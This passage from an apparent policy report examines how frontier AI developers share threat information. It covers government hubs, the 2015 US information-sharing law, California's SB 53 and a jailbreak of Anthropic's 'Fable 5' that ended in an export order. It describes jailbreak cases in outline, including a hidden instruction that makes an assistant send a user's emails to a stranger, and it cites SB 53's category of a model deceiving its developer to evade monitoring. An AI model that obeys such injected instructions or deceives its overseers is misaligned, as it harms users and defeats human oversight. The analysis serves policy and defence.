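The drawback of a government hub is that the government also regulates, prosecutes and buys from the companies that report to it. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, so a developer will want to know which officials would see its report and what they could do with it.

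### The defence contractors' hub

The US Department of Defense has run a hub since 2008 to exchange threat data with companies that supply the armed forces. Its Cyber Crime Center (DC3) operates the hub, which is called the Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment (DCISE). DCISE started with 16 companies, according to DC3. By 2026 it had more than 1,300, some of them direct competitors, according to its director, Kalka, in *Securing the Defense Ecosystem*.

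Contractors must report some incidents within 72 hours of discovery, mainly those that affect defence information or the systems that hold it, and keep the affected disks for 90 days in case the department wants to examine them. They can report anything else voluntarily. Both kinds of report go through the same online form, which marks each field as either for DC3 staff only or for sharing, so contractors know as they fill it in which answers other companies may read.

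DC3's analysts combine the reports with government data and public research, and do not name the contractor unless it has agreed. They also have to remove other identifying details. The programme's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defined "attribution information" as anything that identifies a participant directly, or indirectly through a group of details that someone could trace back to it. This is close to Sweeney's idea of a quasi-identifier. An analyst applying the rule to the invented report would have to remove any mention of either the Orrin-3 chips or the Quillstone backup tool, because together they identify the victim.

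The programme's size also helps keep victims anonymous. With 16 members, each recipient had 15 candidates, and the three clues from the earlier example would have identified the victim with 87% probability. With 1,300 members, the probability is about 7%. Some contractors are still easy to recognise; very few companies build submarine reactors, for example.

In the 2025 financial year, DCISE distributed 131,000 indicators of compromise, or about 360 a day. Two addresses from an AI developer would attract no attention among so many. DCISE also sent 132 "TIPPERs", which the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *DCISE Cyber Threat Products* describes as emails that alert a company to suspicious activity or weaknesses specific to it. An intermediary's private warning about Quillstone would work the same way.

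In return, members get classified threat information, technical help and direct contact with the government's analysts, according to the Department of Defense (2016). The Code of Federal Regulations' *DoD's DIB CS Program* sets conditions on how they use the information. Unless the department agrees otherwise, a member may use it only on systems based in the United States, may share it only with colleagues who are US citizens and need to know it, and may not build it into a product. These terms would be awkward for AI developers, which employ many foreign researchers and have large offices abroad.

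Members seem to find the programme useful. In a 2019 survey cited by a DCISE official in Active Cyber's *Krystal Covey of DCISE Discusses the DoD DIB Threat Information Sharing Program*, 80% of respondents said DCISE's information had helped reduce risk at their organisation, and 65% said it had alerted them to a threat they hadn't known about. The survey covered the reports companies received but didn't cover what they left out of the reports they sent.

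Anonymity within the programme is also limited, because officials may still give identifying details to law-enforcement and counterintelligence investigators. Contractors accept this partly because the department is their customer and already requires them to report serious incidents. AI developers sell to the government too, but most of their revenue comes from elsewhere, so they could more easily decline to join.

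### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often called CISA 2015, but separate from the agency CISA) applies to companies in every industry. It covers reports that companies send to one another as well as to the government, so it can protect the FMF's exchange even if the government receives no reports.

Its protections apply to "cyber threat indicators", a broader term than indicators of compromise, and to "defensive measures", such as a rule for detecting an attack.

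| Provision | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to share | Lets companies share indicators for a cybersecurity purpose despite other laws | The sender must first remove personal details that have nothing to do with the threat |
| Sender's restrictions | Requires companies to respect lawful limits the sender puts on sharing or use | No specific penalty for ignoring them |
| Liability | Requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over sharing or receiving an indicator | Doesn't cover lawsuits over the break-in itself |
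| Antitrust | Lets competitors exchange indicators and help one another investigate | Doesn't cover exchanges of prices, customer lists or future competitive plans |
| Public records | Exempts indicators shared with government from federal, state and local records requests | Doesn't prevent leaks |
| Regulatory use | Stops governments from using these indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities | They can still inform cybersecurity rules |
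| Trade secrets | Preserves legal protection for secrets in reports to the federal government | Applies only if the information was protected already |

The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) would help the victim in the invented report. Dunmere Labs, whose contractor lost the sign-in token, couldn't sue the victim for passing on an indicator that mentioned Dunmere. Shareholders could still sue the victim for poor security or for misleading them. The Act doesn't require anyone to send a warning. It also doesn't require recipients to act on one, which should reassure them.

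The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* gives the Traffic Light Protocol some of the legal force it otherwise lacks. It requires a company that receives an indicator to "comply with otherwise lawful restrictions" from the sender, and a RED label is arguably such a restriction. The Act leaves contracts between companies in force, however, so Amazon would still owe Anthropic any confidentiality it had promised as a cloud provider.

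To get the liability protection, a company that sends an indicator to the government by email, web form or automated link must normally use the Department of Homeland Security's system. The exceptions are follow-up messages about an indicator it has already shared and messages to its own federal regulator. A developer that emailed an indicator to the AI specialists it knows at the Commerce Department might therefore lose the protection.

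The department's system then passes the indicator on automatically. The U.S. Code lists seven recipients: the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Officials can't delay or edit an indicator on its way unless the heads of all seven have agreed to the same controls. CISA has a process for hiding the identity of companies that submit through its automated programme. But the content of their submissions still reaches the Justice Department, which enforces antitrust law, and the Commerce Department, which administers export controls.

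According to the U.S. Code, the Act lets these departments use an indicator only for cybersecurity, to respond to specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, to protect children, and to prosecute certain crimes, including fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. The ban on regulatory use covers only a company's "lawful activities", so it is less clear whether the ban applies if the report shows that the victim broke a security rule. A regulator can also ask the victim for the same facts directly.

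### How much of a report counts as an indicator

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) limits the term "cyber threat indicator" to information "necessary to describe or identify" items such as a security vulnerability, a way of defeating a security control, or the harm an incident caused, including a description of what the intruder took.

Most of the partly redacted version of the invented report meets this test, including the attacker's addresses, the stolen token, the backup account's excessive permissions, the slow copying and the theft of part of an unreleased model. The codename "Larkspur" and the victim's name probably don't, because recipients can understand the attack without them. The Act therefore protects the details that recipients need most and gives the victim another reason to remove those that would identify it.

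The Act requires the sender to remove irrelevant personal information about individuals, such as the name of the contractor whose laptop the attackers stole data from. It doesn't require anyone to hide which company was attacked, so a report could comply fully and still let five rivals identify the victim.

### Jailbreaks and distillation

Jailbreaks are harder to fit into these definitions, although they are among the few things FMF members are known to have shared. Under the Act, a security control is a measure that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its data. Whether a model's safeguard qualifies depends on what the jailbreak does:

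- **A hidden instruction makes an AI assistant send a user's emails to a stranger.** This fits well, because someone has obtained confidential data without permission.
- **A user gets a model to write malicious software and attacks another company with it.** The attack is clearly a cybersecurity threat, so details needed to describe it should qualify.
- **A user gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus.** This fits poorly. The developer's systems work as before and nobody has stolen its data. The safeguard was there to protect the public, not the computer.

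The third case may not count as a cybersecurity threat, because the definition excludes an action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service", and a user who only typed a forbidden question may have done nothing more. A lawyer could argue that this case also damages the system's integrity, because the user made it do something its owner had forbidden. The FMF's category of dangerous capabilities fits the definitions even less well, because a model's knowledge of biology isn't an attack on anyone's computers.

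Distillation raises the same difficulty. A company that pays for an account and trains its own model on the answers has mainly broken its contract. If it used a business account, the exclusion for breaches of consumer terms may not apply, but the developer must still show an unauthorised attempt to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems or data. The developer has a better case if the copier used stolen accounts or disguised its location to get round a block. Even then, the antitrust exemption doesn't cover customer lists, which developers may need to compare.

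Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says he thinks he could make a good argument that the present definitions cover much of what AI requires, but would "absolutely" like to see them updated for threats such as distillation attacks. A good argument may not satisfy a cautious lawyer, because if a court decided that a jailbreak wasn't an indicator, the developer would lose all of the Act's protections for that report, including the limit on regulatory use.

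### A law that keeps expiring

The Act first expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived it for short periods, usually in bills to fund the government. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the September 2026 bill extended it to 11 December. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that on 8 December the House introduced a bill to fund the government until 19 March 2027, which would extend the Act again. Three days before the Act was due to expire, Congress had not yet passed that bill.

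Few people in Congress oppose the Act itself. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants to add a ban on government pressure over online speech. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal. In November, 35 industry groups pressed Congress to act (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). Businesses asked for another ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Their prospects may improve in 2027, when Democrats take over the Senate. Matishak expects Maggie Hassan, who has co-sponsored a ten-year extension, to lead the committee.

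If the Act lapses, it still protects reports that companies shared before the lapse, but not new ones. One Senate bill would have applied the protections retroactively to the 2025 gap, but a company can't count on Congress doing that. A company that discovers an intruder during a lapse therefore has a legal reason to delay its report, even though the report would be most useful right away.

The practical effect so far seems modest. Daniel hasn't seen "too much change" in how much companies share, but thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting or expanding. The FMF is trying to expand, so it may be more exposed than an established group. Days before the first lapse, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that the agency had no final plan for continuing automated sharing without the Act.

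### Federal plans for AI

The federal government has announced several channels for AI threats, but none yet appears to do for AI developers what DCISE does for defence contractors.

The closest thing to a government hub for AI threat data is the AI-ISAC, an information sharing and analysis centre that the White House proposed in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, with help from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber office. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a draft memo was still circulating within the government and that there was no timeline. He said officials didn't want to duplicate private groups' work, as Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development,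 CISA official says* reported. The centre doesn't appear to have opened since.

The administration has launched a clearinghouse for software flaws. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters report from July, describes a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share vulnerabilities that advanced models have found. Sharing these is much easier for a developer than reporting a break-in. If Anthropic's model finds a flaw in a bank's software, the report doesn't embarrass Anthropic. It might embarrass the bank, but the bank is harder to identify because it is one of thousands.

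President Trump's AI task force met on 12 November and discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Members also discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. They adopted no new protection, and the discussion of legal fears was about companies that run essential services, not AI developers with intruders in their own systems.

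The task force also lacks CISA, the agency with the most experience. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA has been absent from public discussion of the group, and that experts think this could hamper the group's work with infrastructure operators. In August, the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the government declare AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that this would give developers free help with incidents and real-time threat intelligence. A former homeland security official quoted in the article predicted a turf war over who would lead. Designation could also bring developers under a 2022 law that requires critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours.

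*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for an AI threat fusion center. A fusion center is usually an office where several agencies combine what they know. Hersman argues that the government and Anthropic had to improvise in June because they had no routine way to establish shared facts. She is more worried about biology than about cybersecurity, where attacks are common and channels for unclassified information already exist. For biological threats, she writes, government and industry have no established channel, and the most useful intelligence is highly classified. Several think tanks have made similar proposals, including one for a single federal "fusion point" for information about AI risks.

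A fusion center would be best at sending intelligence to developers. Hersman acknowledges that trust between the two sides is low, which makes it harder to get candid reports in return. DCISE gives contractors written rules on what happens to identifying details, and a new center would probably need similar rules before developers would tell it about break-ins.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

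The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it

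The theft of model weights alone therefore doesn't count. The victim in the invented report would have nothing to report under the first category unless someone was hurt as a result. Even the break-in at Hugging Face may not qualify, because nobody was injured and lawyers could argue about whether the models deceived OpenAI and whether the test was designed to provoke their behaviour.

The report can be short. The state's form must ask for the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The public can't obtain the report through a records request, but state officials may send it to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The developer's name can therefore be shared much more widely than it would be by FMF staff.

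From January 2027 the office must also publish an annual summary of incidents in "anonymized and aggregated" form. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security or a whistleblower's identity. These summaries will test whether anonymity can work with very few reporters. Suppose the law covers eight companies and the first summary describes one incident. Each of the seven companies that didn't report the incident can rule itself out, leaving it with seven candidates. If the summary contains three clues like those in the earlier example, it identifies the developer with 94% probability.

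The state can try to keep a developer anonymous by publishing only the total number of incidents, but readers would then learn nothing about how to prevent the next one. Even a total could identify the developer if the press had covered only one serious incident that year, because readers would assume it was the one counted. Anonymity matters less for the categories that require an injury, because those events would probably become public anyway. It matters most when a model deceives its developer, which can happen without any outsider noticing.

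### Should sharing stay separate from reporting?

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) warns that if sharing information triggers a duty to report it, companies "will rationally limit what they share". An engineer who notices something odd would have to ask a lawyer whether it was reportable before mentioning it to colleagues at other firms. The FMF doesn't oppose mandatory reporting as such, but it wants narrow definitions of what must be reported, so that serious cases don't get lost among trivial ones, and deadlines that leave time to find out what happened.

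SB 53 requires a developer to report certain incidents within 15 days of discovering them, whether or not it tells the FMF. But telling the FMF can create evidence of when the developer discovered an incident. If a developer describes an incident to five rivals on 3 March and reports it to California on 30 March, the earlier message is good evidence that it missed the deadline. A lawyer might advise the developer to say nothing to its rivals until it has decided whether the incident is reportable.

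A voluntary system, however, lets a company stay silent about the incidents that others most need to hear about. OpenAI told neither the FBI nor the public about the 2023 intrusion, and broke no known reporting rule. On the earlier estimates, a self-interested victim in a group of six would withhold a report containing even one clue. Keeping sharing separate from reporting makes members more comfortable but does not solve this problem. It also suits companies that would prefer not to report at all, so the argument for it deserves some caution when it comes from a body they fund.

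DCISE is evidence that compulsory and voluntary reporting can coexist. It passes on lessons from both kinds of report, so other contractors learn even from companies that would have preferred not to report. The programme has grown under this arrangement, but that shows only that companies like to receive its warnings. Companies might include more in their voluntary reports if the compulsory ones went to another body.

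A duty to report also works only if breaking it costs more than obeying it. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation for the largest developers. On the earlier assumptions, a 1% chance that the victim's name would leak carried an expected cost of $45 million. A developer that weighed only these two numbers would stay silent. But it would also risk a scandal if someone found out, and SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers.

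The two positions are partly compatible. A law could require developers to report a short list of serious events, including the theft of frontier model weights, to one government office. It could also bar regulators from using what a developer tells other developers as evidence that it reported late or had poor security. The 2015 Act already limits how governments can use indicators that companies share with them, so Congress would be extending an existing idea. A developer whose weights were stolen would have to tell the government, but it would have less to fear from warning its rivals. Legal protection would not remove the risk that those rivals recognise it as the victim, because the group has only six members.

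## The Fable 5 case: a finding about one member reaches the government

In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon had found a way past the safeguards of a new Anthropic model. A day later it issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models. The case involves a source but no victim of an attack, because nobody had broken into Anthropic. It is the best-documented example of one FMF member telling officials about a weakness in another's product.

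### From a test at Amazon to an export order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work, while Fable 5 was for general use and had much stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got past those safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

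The finding may have reached the government by chance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two people familiar with Amazon who said that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. He added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports a different version from Politico's source, who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model.

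The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

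The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which relays Politico's reporting, describes senior officials trying for about 24 hours to persuade the company to take the model down voluntarily. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes and did not explain the threat.

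### Whether Amazon told Anthropic first

Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" of the flaw, before Jassy's call. Anthropic doesn't mention this in either of its two accounts. On the evening of the order, Anthropic said it had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the government's decision, so it had a copy by then.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, had probably seen the report by then too. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that Anthropic shared it with her privately and that nobody expected an export control. This suggests that Anthropic had the findings before the order, but doesn't show whether it had them before Jassy spoke to Bessent.

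The order matters because the FMF's founders promised to follow responsible disclosure. Even if Amazon told Anthropic first, Anthropic had at most two days between releasing the model and the call to Bessent.

### How serious the finding was

Officials considered the finding a threat to national security. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* quotes a source familiar with the government's thinking as saying the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to do one or the other and that he had refused. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

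Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said they were already known. While the models were offline, it gave other models the same tasks. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so officials who had Amazon's report could repeat the test.

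Moussouris concluded that the researchers had asked for the kind of help defenders need every day. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but she told The Atlantic that it was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). A second outside expert, Andrew Morris of GreyNoise Intelligence, said the information was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information", GeekWire reported. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter adds little on this point because, by Moussouris's account, her colleagues hadn't read the paper.

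The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic's view that the finding was minor. Moussouris was partly wrong about the remedy, however. She had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, but Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. As she had warned, the fix also harms legitimate users, because the filter blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

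### Other grievances against Anthropic

The government had other reasons to act. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials suspected a China-linked group of having accessed Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations.

The government and Anthropic had also disagreed earlier over who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government approved a list of 111 organisations and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecoms company's access when asked, but the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

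Officials said the order had nothing to do with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but they were more open about disliking the company's manner. "They screwed us," one told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026). The article also reports that the administration viewed Moussouris, the outside reviewer, as a "radical Democrat". The review was supposed to help settle a technical dispute, but the choice of reviewer became another grievance.

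If officials were already preparing controls, Amazon's report may have been more of an opportunity to act than a reason to. The order is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat a similar report about a company they trusted.

### How Amazon came to be named

The finding was about Anthropic's product, so only its source could be anonymous. In a post quoted by The Next Web's *Amazon’s CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026), Sacks did not name Amazon, but he described the source as "a highly credible trusted partner of both Anthropic and the USG" (the US government). This description is a quasi-identifier, because the obvious candidates were Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all had ties to Anthropic and sold to the government.

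People who knew about the calls talked to reporters, so the reporters didn't need to guess. The Information was the first to report Jassy's role, on Saturday 13 June, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). A Reuters story naming him was on The Straits Times' website about 21 hours after the order. Amazon would not confirm the conversations and said only that governments often seek its advice. Anthropic itself named Amazon on 30 June.

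In the earlier leak example, each person who knows a name has a 0.1% chance of passing it on. At that rate, if 50 people at Amazon, Anthropic and the White House knew the source, the chance of a leak would be about 5%. One case can't establish a rate, but 0.1% looks far too low when both sides of a public dispute have reasons to talk to reporters.

Axios also reported that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, though GeekWire took that figure to include Amazon. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, goes further and says that researchers at several other companies had also got past the safeguards. Press coverage in June did not name the other companies. Anthropic named only Amazon, and there is no sign that anyone named the others in the weeks after.

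The FMF has only four members besides Amazon and Anthropic, so if Axios's count is right, at least one caller came from outside the group. All the callers could have been members if GeekWire's count is right, though there is no evidence that any of the other four called. The unnamed companies were harder to identify than Amazon because they are not known to have had a written report in circulation, and many technology companies can reach senior officials. Reporters may also have had less reason to look for them once they had identified Amazon.

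Being named did Amazon little visible harm. One engineer said colleagues joked that the company had "snitched", and Fortune (2026) asked why it would "tattle on a product it owns a slice of". But by the end of the month Amazon was working with Anthropic on a way to rate such findings. Anthropic, which had not chosen to share anything about this flaw with officials, had lost its best models for more than two weeks.

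### What a firm would now expect

The case is only a loose guide to what would happen after a break-in. Anyone with access to a model can test it, so Amazon didn't need Anthropic's cooperation, and Anthropic couldn't have kept the flaw secret by staying silent. Evidence of an intrusion, however, is mostly in the records of the victim or its cloud provider. The reported calls went directly to officials, and no account suggests that Amazon used the FMF's channel, so the case doesn't show whether members obey the FMF's rules.

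The case changes what a member might reasonably fear. If Google found a similar flaw in an OpenAI model and told an official, it would have to expect that its name could reach the press within a day and that it would have no control over the government's response. Jassy had raised concerns about every leading developer, but the order covered only Anthropic.

Google could tell only OpenAI about a flaw, which is safer for both companies. OpenAI would then need to fix it quickly, because the warning would be evidence that OpenAI knew about it. One official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway.

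A developer that finds a flaw in its own model must consider that any of the other five members might mention it to officials, perhaps as casually as Jassy is said to have done. The expected benefit of sharing in the earlier condition was $3 million. If a forced withdrawal would cost the developer $500 million (an invented figure), a 0.6% chance of withdrawal would cancel that benefit. The FMF's published list of permitted uses does not include alerting the government, but a member that found the same flaw through its own tests, as Amazon did, would not be using a shared report.

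Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI developers from being open with the government. OpenAI and Anthropic still publicly disclosed break-ins by their own models in July, although in both cases outsiders already knew part of the story. The officials' version also gives developers a reason to be candid, since it implies that a company can keep its model on sale by responding quickly. An official also told Axios that other developers' models weren't capable enough to pose the same threat, but that would reassure those developers only until their models became as capable as Mythos.

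### A shared scale for jailbreaks

Part of the dispute arose because the two sides had no common measure of severity. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version soon after Fable 5 returned.

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in Anthropic's draft runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four measures and add up the scores to get its level. The last column applies the measures to Amazon's finding, based on what Anthropic and Moussouris have said about it.

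| Measure | What raises the score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do more than existing tools allow | None, if other models can do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works for many kinds of attack | Narrow |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes little effort or skill to mount an attack | Needed manual work |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Low while confidential, higher after the press coverage |

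If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0, the bottom of the scale. Anthropic's test results would therefore put Amazon's finding there. Officials could still have disputed the score, but they would have had to name something Fable 5 could do that the other models couldn't.

The same jailbreak can score differently over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then would have scored highly, assuming no other tool could find it. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

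A technique gets zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Confidential reporting therefore lowers the overall score, which gives developers a reason to welcome private reports and keep them private. A member could also send the others a provisional score before it was ready to share the technique, so they would know how urgently to prepare.

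Assessors can raise the final level above the calculated one but can't lower it. They might raise it if the model produced one exceptionally dangerous result, or if nobody could fix the problem soon. This rule stops a developer from playing down a bad score, but an official can still argue that the calculation underestimates the danger. The draft doesn't say who settles such a disagreement.

### What the government may do with a report

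CNAS proposes that the government do the assessment itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks and test them on models from across the industry. Depending on the severity, the response would range from a simple fix to cutting off public access. With this process, officials could have learned in June, before the order, whether other models had the same capability. CNAS acknowledges that the process would inform the government's decisions but not determine them.

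After the episode, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, notify them of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share new safeguards for independent testing. It will also send them its threat intelligence reports before publication and take part in the federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Axios expected the clearinghouse to handle reports of jailbreaks too.

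Anthropic's account includes no promise from the government in return, such as a minimum notice period or a rule against using a voluntary report to restrict a model. The severity scale sets out how developers should respond, but leaves officials free to act at any severity level. The 2015 Act limits regulatory use of some shared information, but may not cover a jailbreak like this one.

The Commerce Department both tests developers' safeguards, through its AI centre, and administers the kind of order that took Fable 5 offline, through its export-control bureau. A developer that reports a jailbreak to the department has no buffer like the one NASA provides for pilots, unless the department creates one.

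## Sharing under one's own name inside a closed group

A developer that can't stay anonymous among six firms and doesn't want officials reading its reports can instead sign them. In named sharing, only members of the group know whose report they are reading. The aim is then to limit how members use that knowledge and how far they spread it.

If a cloud provider signed a report about a break-in at a customer, its name would point readers towards its customers, so a fair rule would require the victim's consent first.

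### The case for signing, and the objections

The argument for signing starts from the fact that a small group offers little anonymity. In the earlier invented figures, a report with three clues has an expected cost of $10.1 million if the victim leaves its name off and $10.5 million if it signs, so hiding the name makes almost no difference. But a report with no clues has an expected cost of only $2.5 million unsigned, and signing it makes that about four times as high. A signed report also proves who the victim was, and a court can demand it or an employee can leak it. If the report is unsigned, the victim can still deny a rival's suspicion.

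Security staff seem to want to share data in a closed group of known members without those members knowing who sent which report. *Share and benefit* (Reittinger, Grill and Pernul, 2026) reports interviews with 15 security professionals, mostly at European companies. The interviewees wanted this arrangement, and 14 gave distrust of recipients as an obstacle to sharing. Three of them, two from the same organisation, already shared data in closed groups. They said that the lack of anonymity and getting little in return slowed the exchange, and that they held back more sensitive information.

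This is direct evidence that naming the source can reduce candour, though it comes from very few people. Reittinger and colleagues also point out that hiding the sender works only if the group is big enough and its members are similar enough. Six AI developers don't meet that condition, so they may not be able to share anonymously, as the interviewees preferred to.

A second argument for signing is that recipients can ask questions and judge the answers. An engineer at Google who reads that an intruder stayed below the threshold of a copying alarm could call the victim's engineer and ask how the alarm measured copying. Google would also know whether that company's earlier warnings had been right. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence only after they talked directly.

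An intermediary could relay the questions, though more slowly, and ratings could replace a known reputation. Reittinger and colleagues' prototype platform lets recipients rate a report and can show the sender's average rating without naming the sender. In a group of six, however, a lasting pseudonym would link all of a member's reports, so anyone who identified the source of one would know the source of all of them.

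The remaining argument is that the six firms will deal with one another for years, so a member that misuses a report can lose access to later ones. Whether that threat deters misuse depends on how the gain from misusing a report compares with the value of the later ones.

### When it pays to exploit a rival's report

Suppose a member could use a signed report to win a contract worth $10 million in profit. The other five members' reports are worth $3 million a year to it. If the others discover the misuse, they stop sharing with it permanently, a response game theorists call a grim trigger. The member gains by exploiting the report if

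E > d × v × δ / (1 − δ)

E is the one-time gain, d is the probability that the others find out, and v is the yearly value of their reports. The discount factor δ is what a dollar next year is worth today, allowing for the chance that the exchange ends before then. If δ is 0.9, the future reports are worth 9 times $3 million, or $27 million.

A member that is sure to be found out would lose $27 million to gain $10 million, so it doesn't pursue the contract. If the others find out only one time in ten, the expected loss is $2.7 million and exploiting the report is profitable. The threat deters the member only if the probability of being found out, d, is at least 37%.

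It also matters who carries out the punishment and for how long. The table assumes that each of the five supplies an equal share of the value.

| Who stops sharing with the exploiter | Its loss if they always find out | Its expected loss if they find out one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| All five, permanently | $27 million | $2.7 million |
| The victim alone, permanently | $5.4 million | $0.5 million |
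| All five, for one year | $2.7 million | $0.3 million |

A ban outweighs the $10 million contract only if it is permanent, all five members impose it, and detection is certain. The other four may be reluctant to join in, because they would lose the exploiter's reports too. If the exploiter were a cloud provider, they might also lose warnings about intruders in their own accounts.

Signing makes detection somewhat easier, though a victim would still have five suspects. A victim that signed its report can complain to the other members when a rival's salesperson hints at the break-in, whereas an anonymous victim would identify itself by complaining.

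The threat also weakens if members doubt that the exchange will last. If the exchange has a 40% chance of ending each year, on top of the original discount, δ falls to 0.54 and the future reports are worth only $3.5 million. A member would then exploit the report even if it was certain to be caught. The example also treats a company as a single decision-maker, but a salesperson who earns a bonus on the contract gains immediately, while the security team bears the loss of future reports.

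### How nuclear operators judge one another

US nuclear operators have used peer pressure inside a closed group for more than four decades. In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and that December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other*, by Rees, was the first in-depth account of how the industry changed. Officials told Rees that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards, executives saw that one badly run plant could turn the public and the government against every operator.

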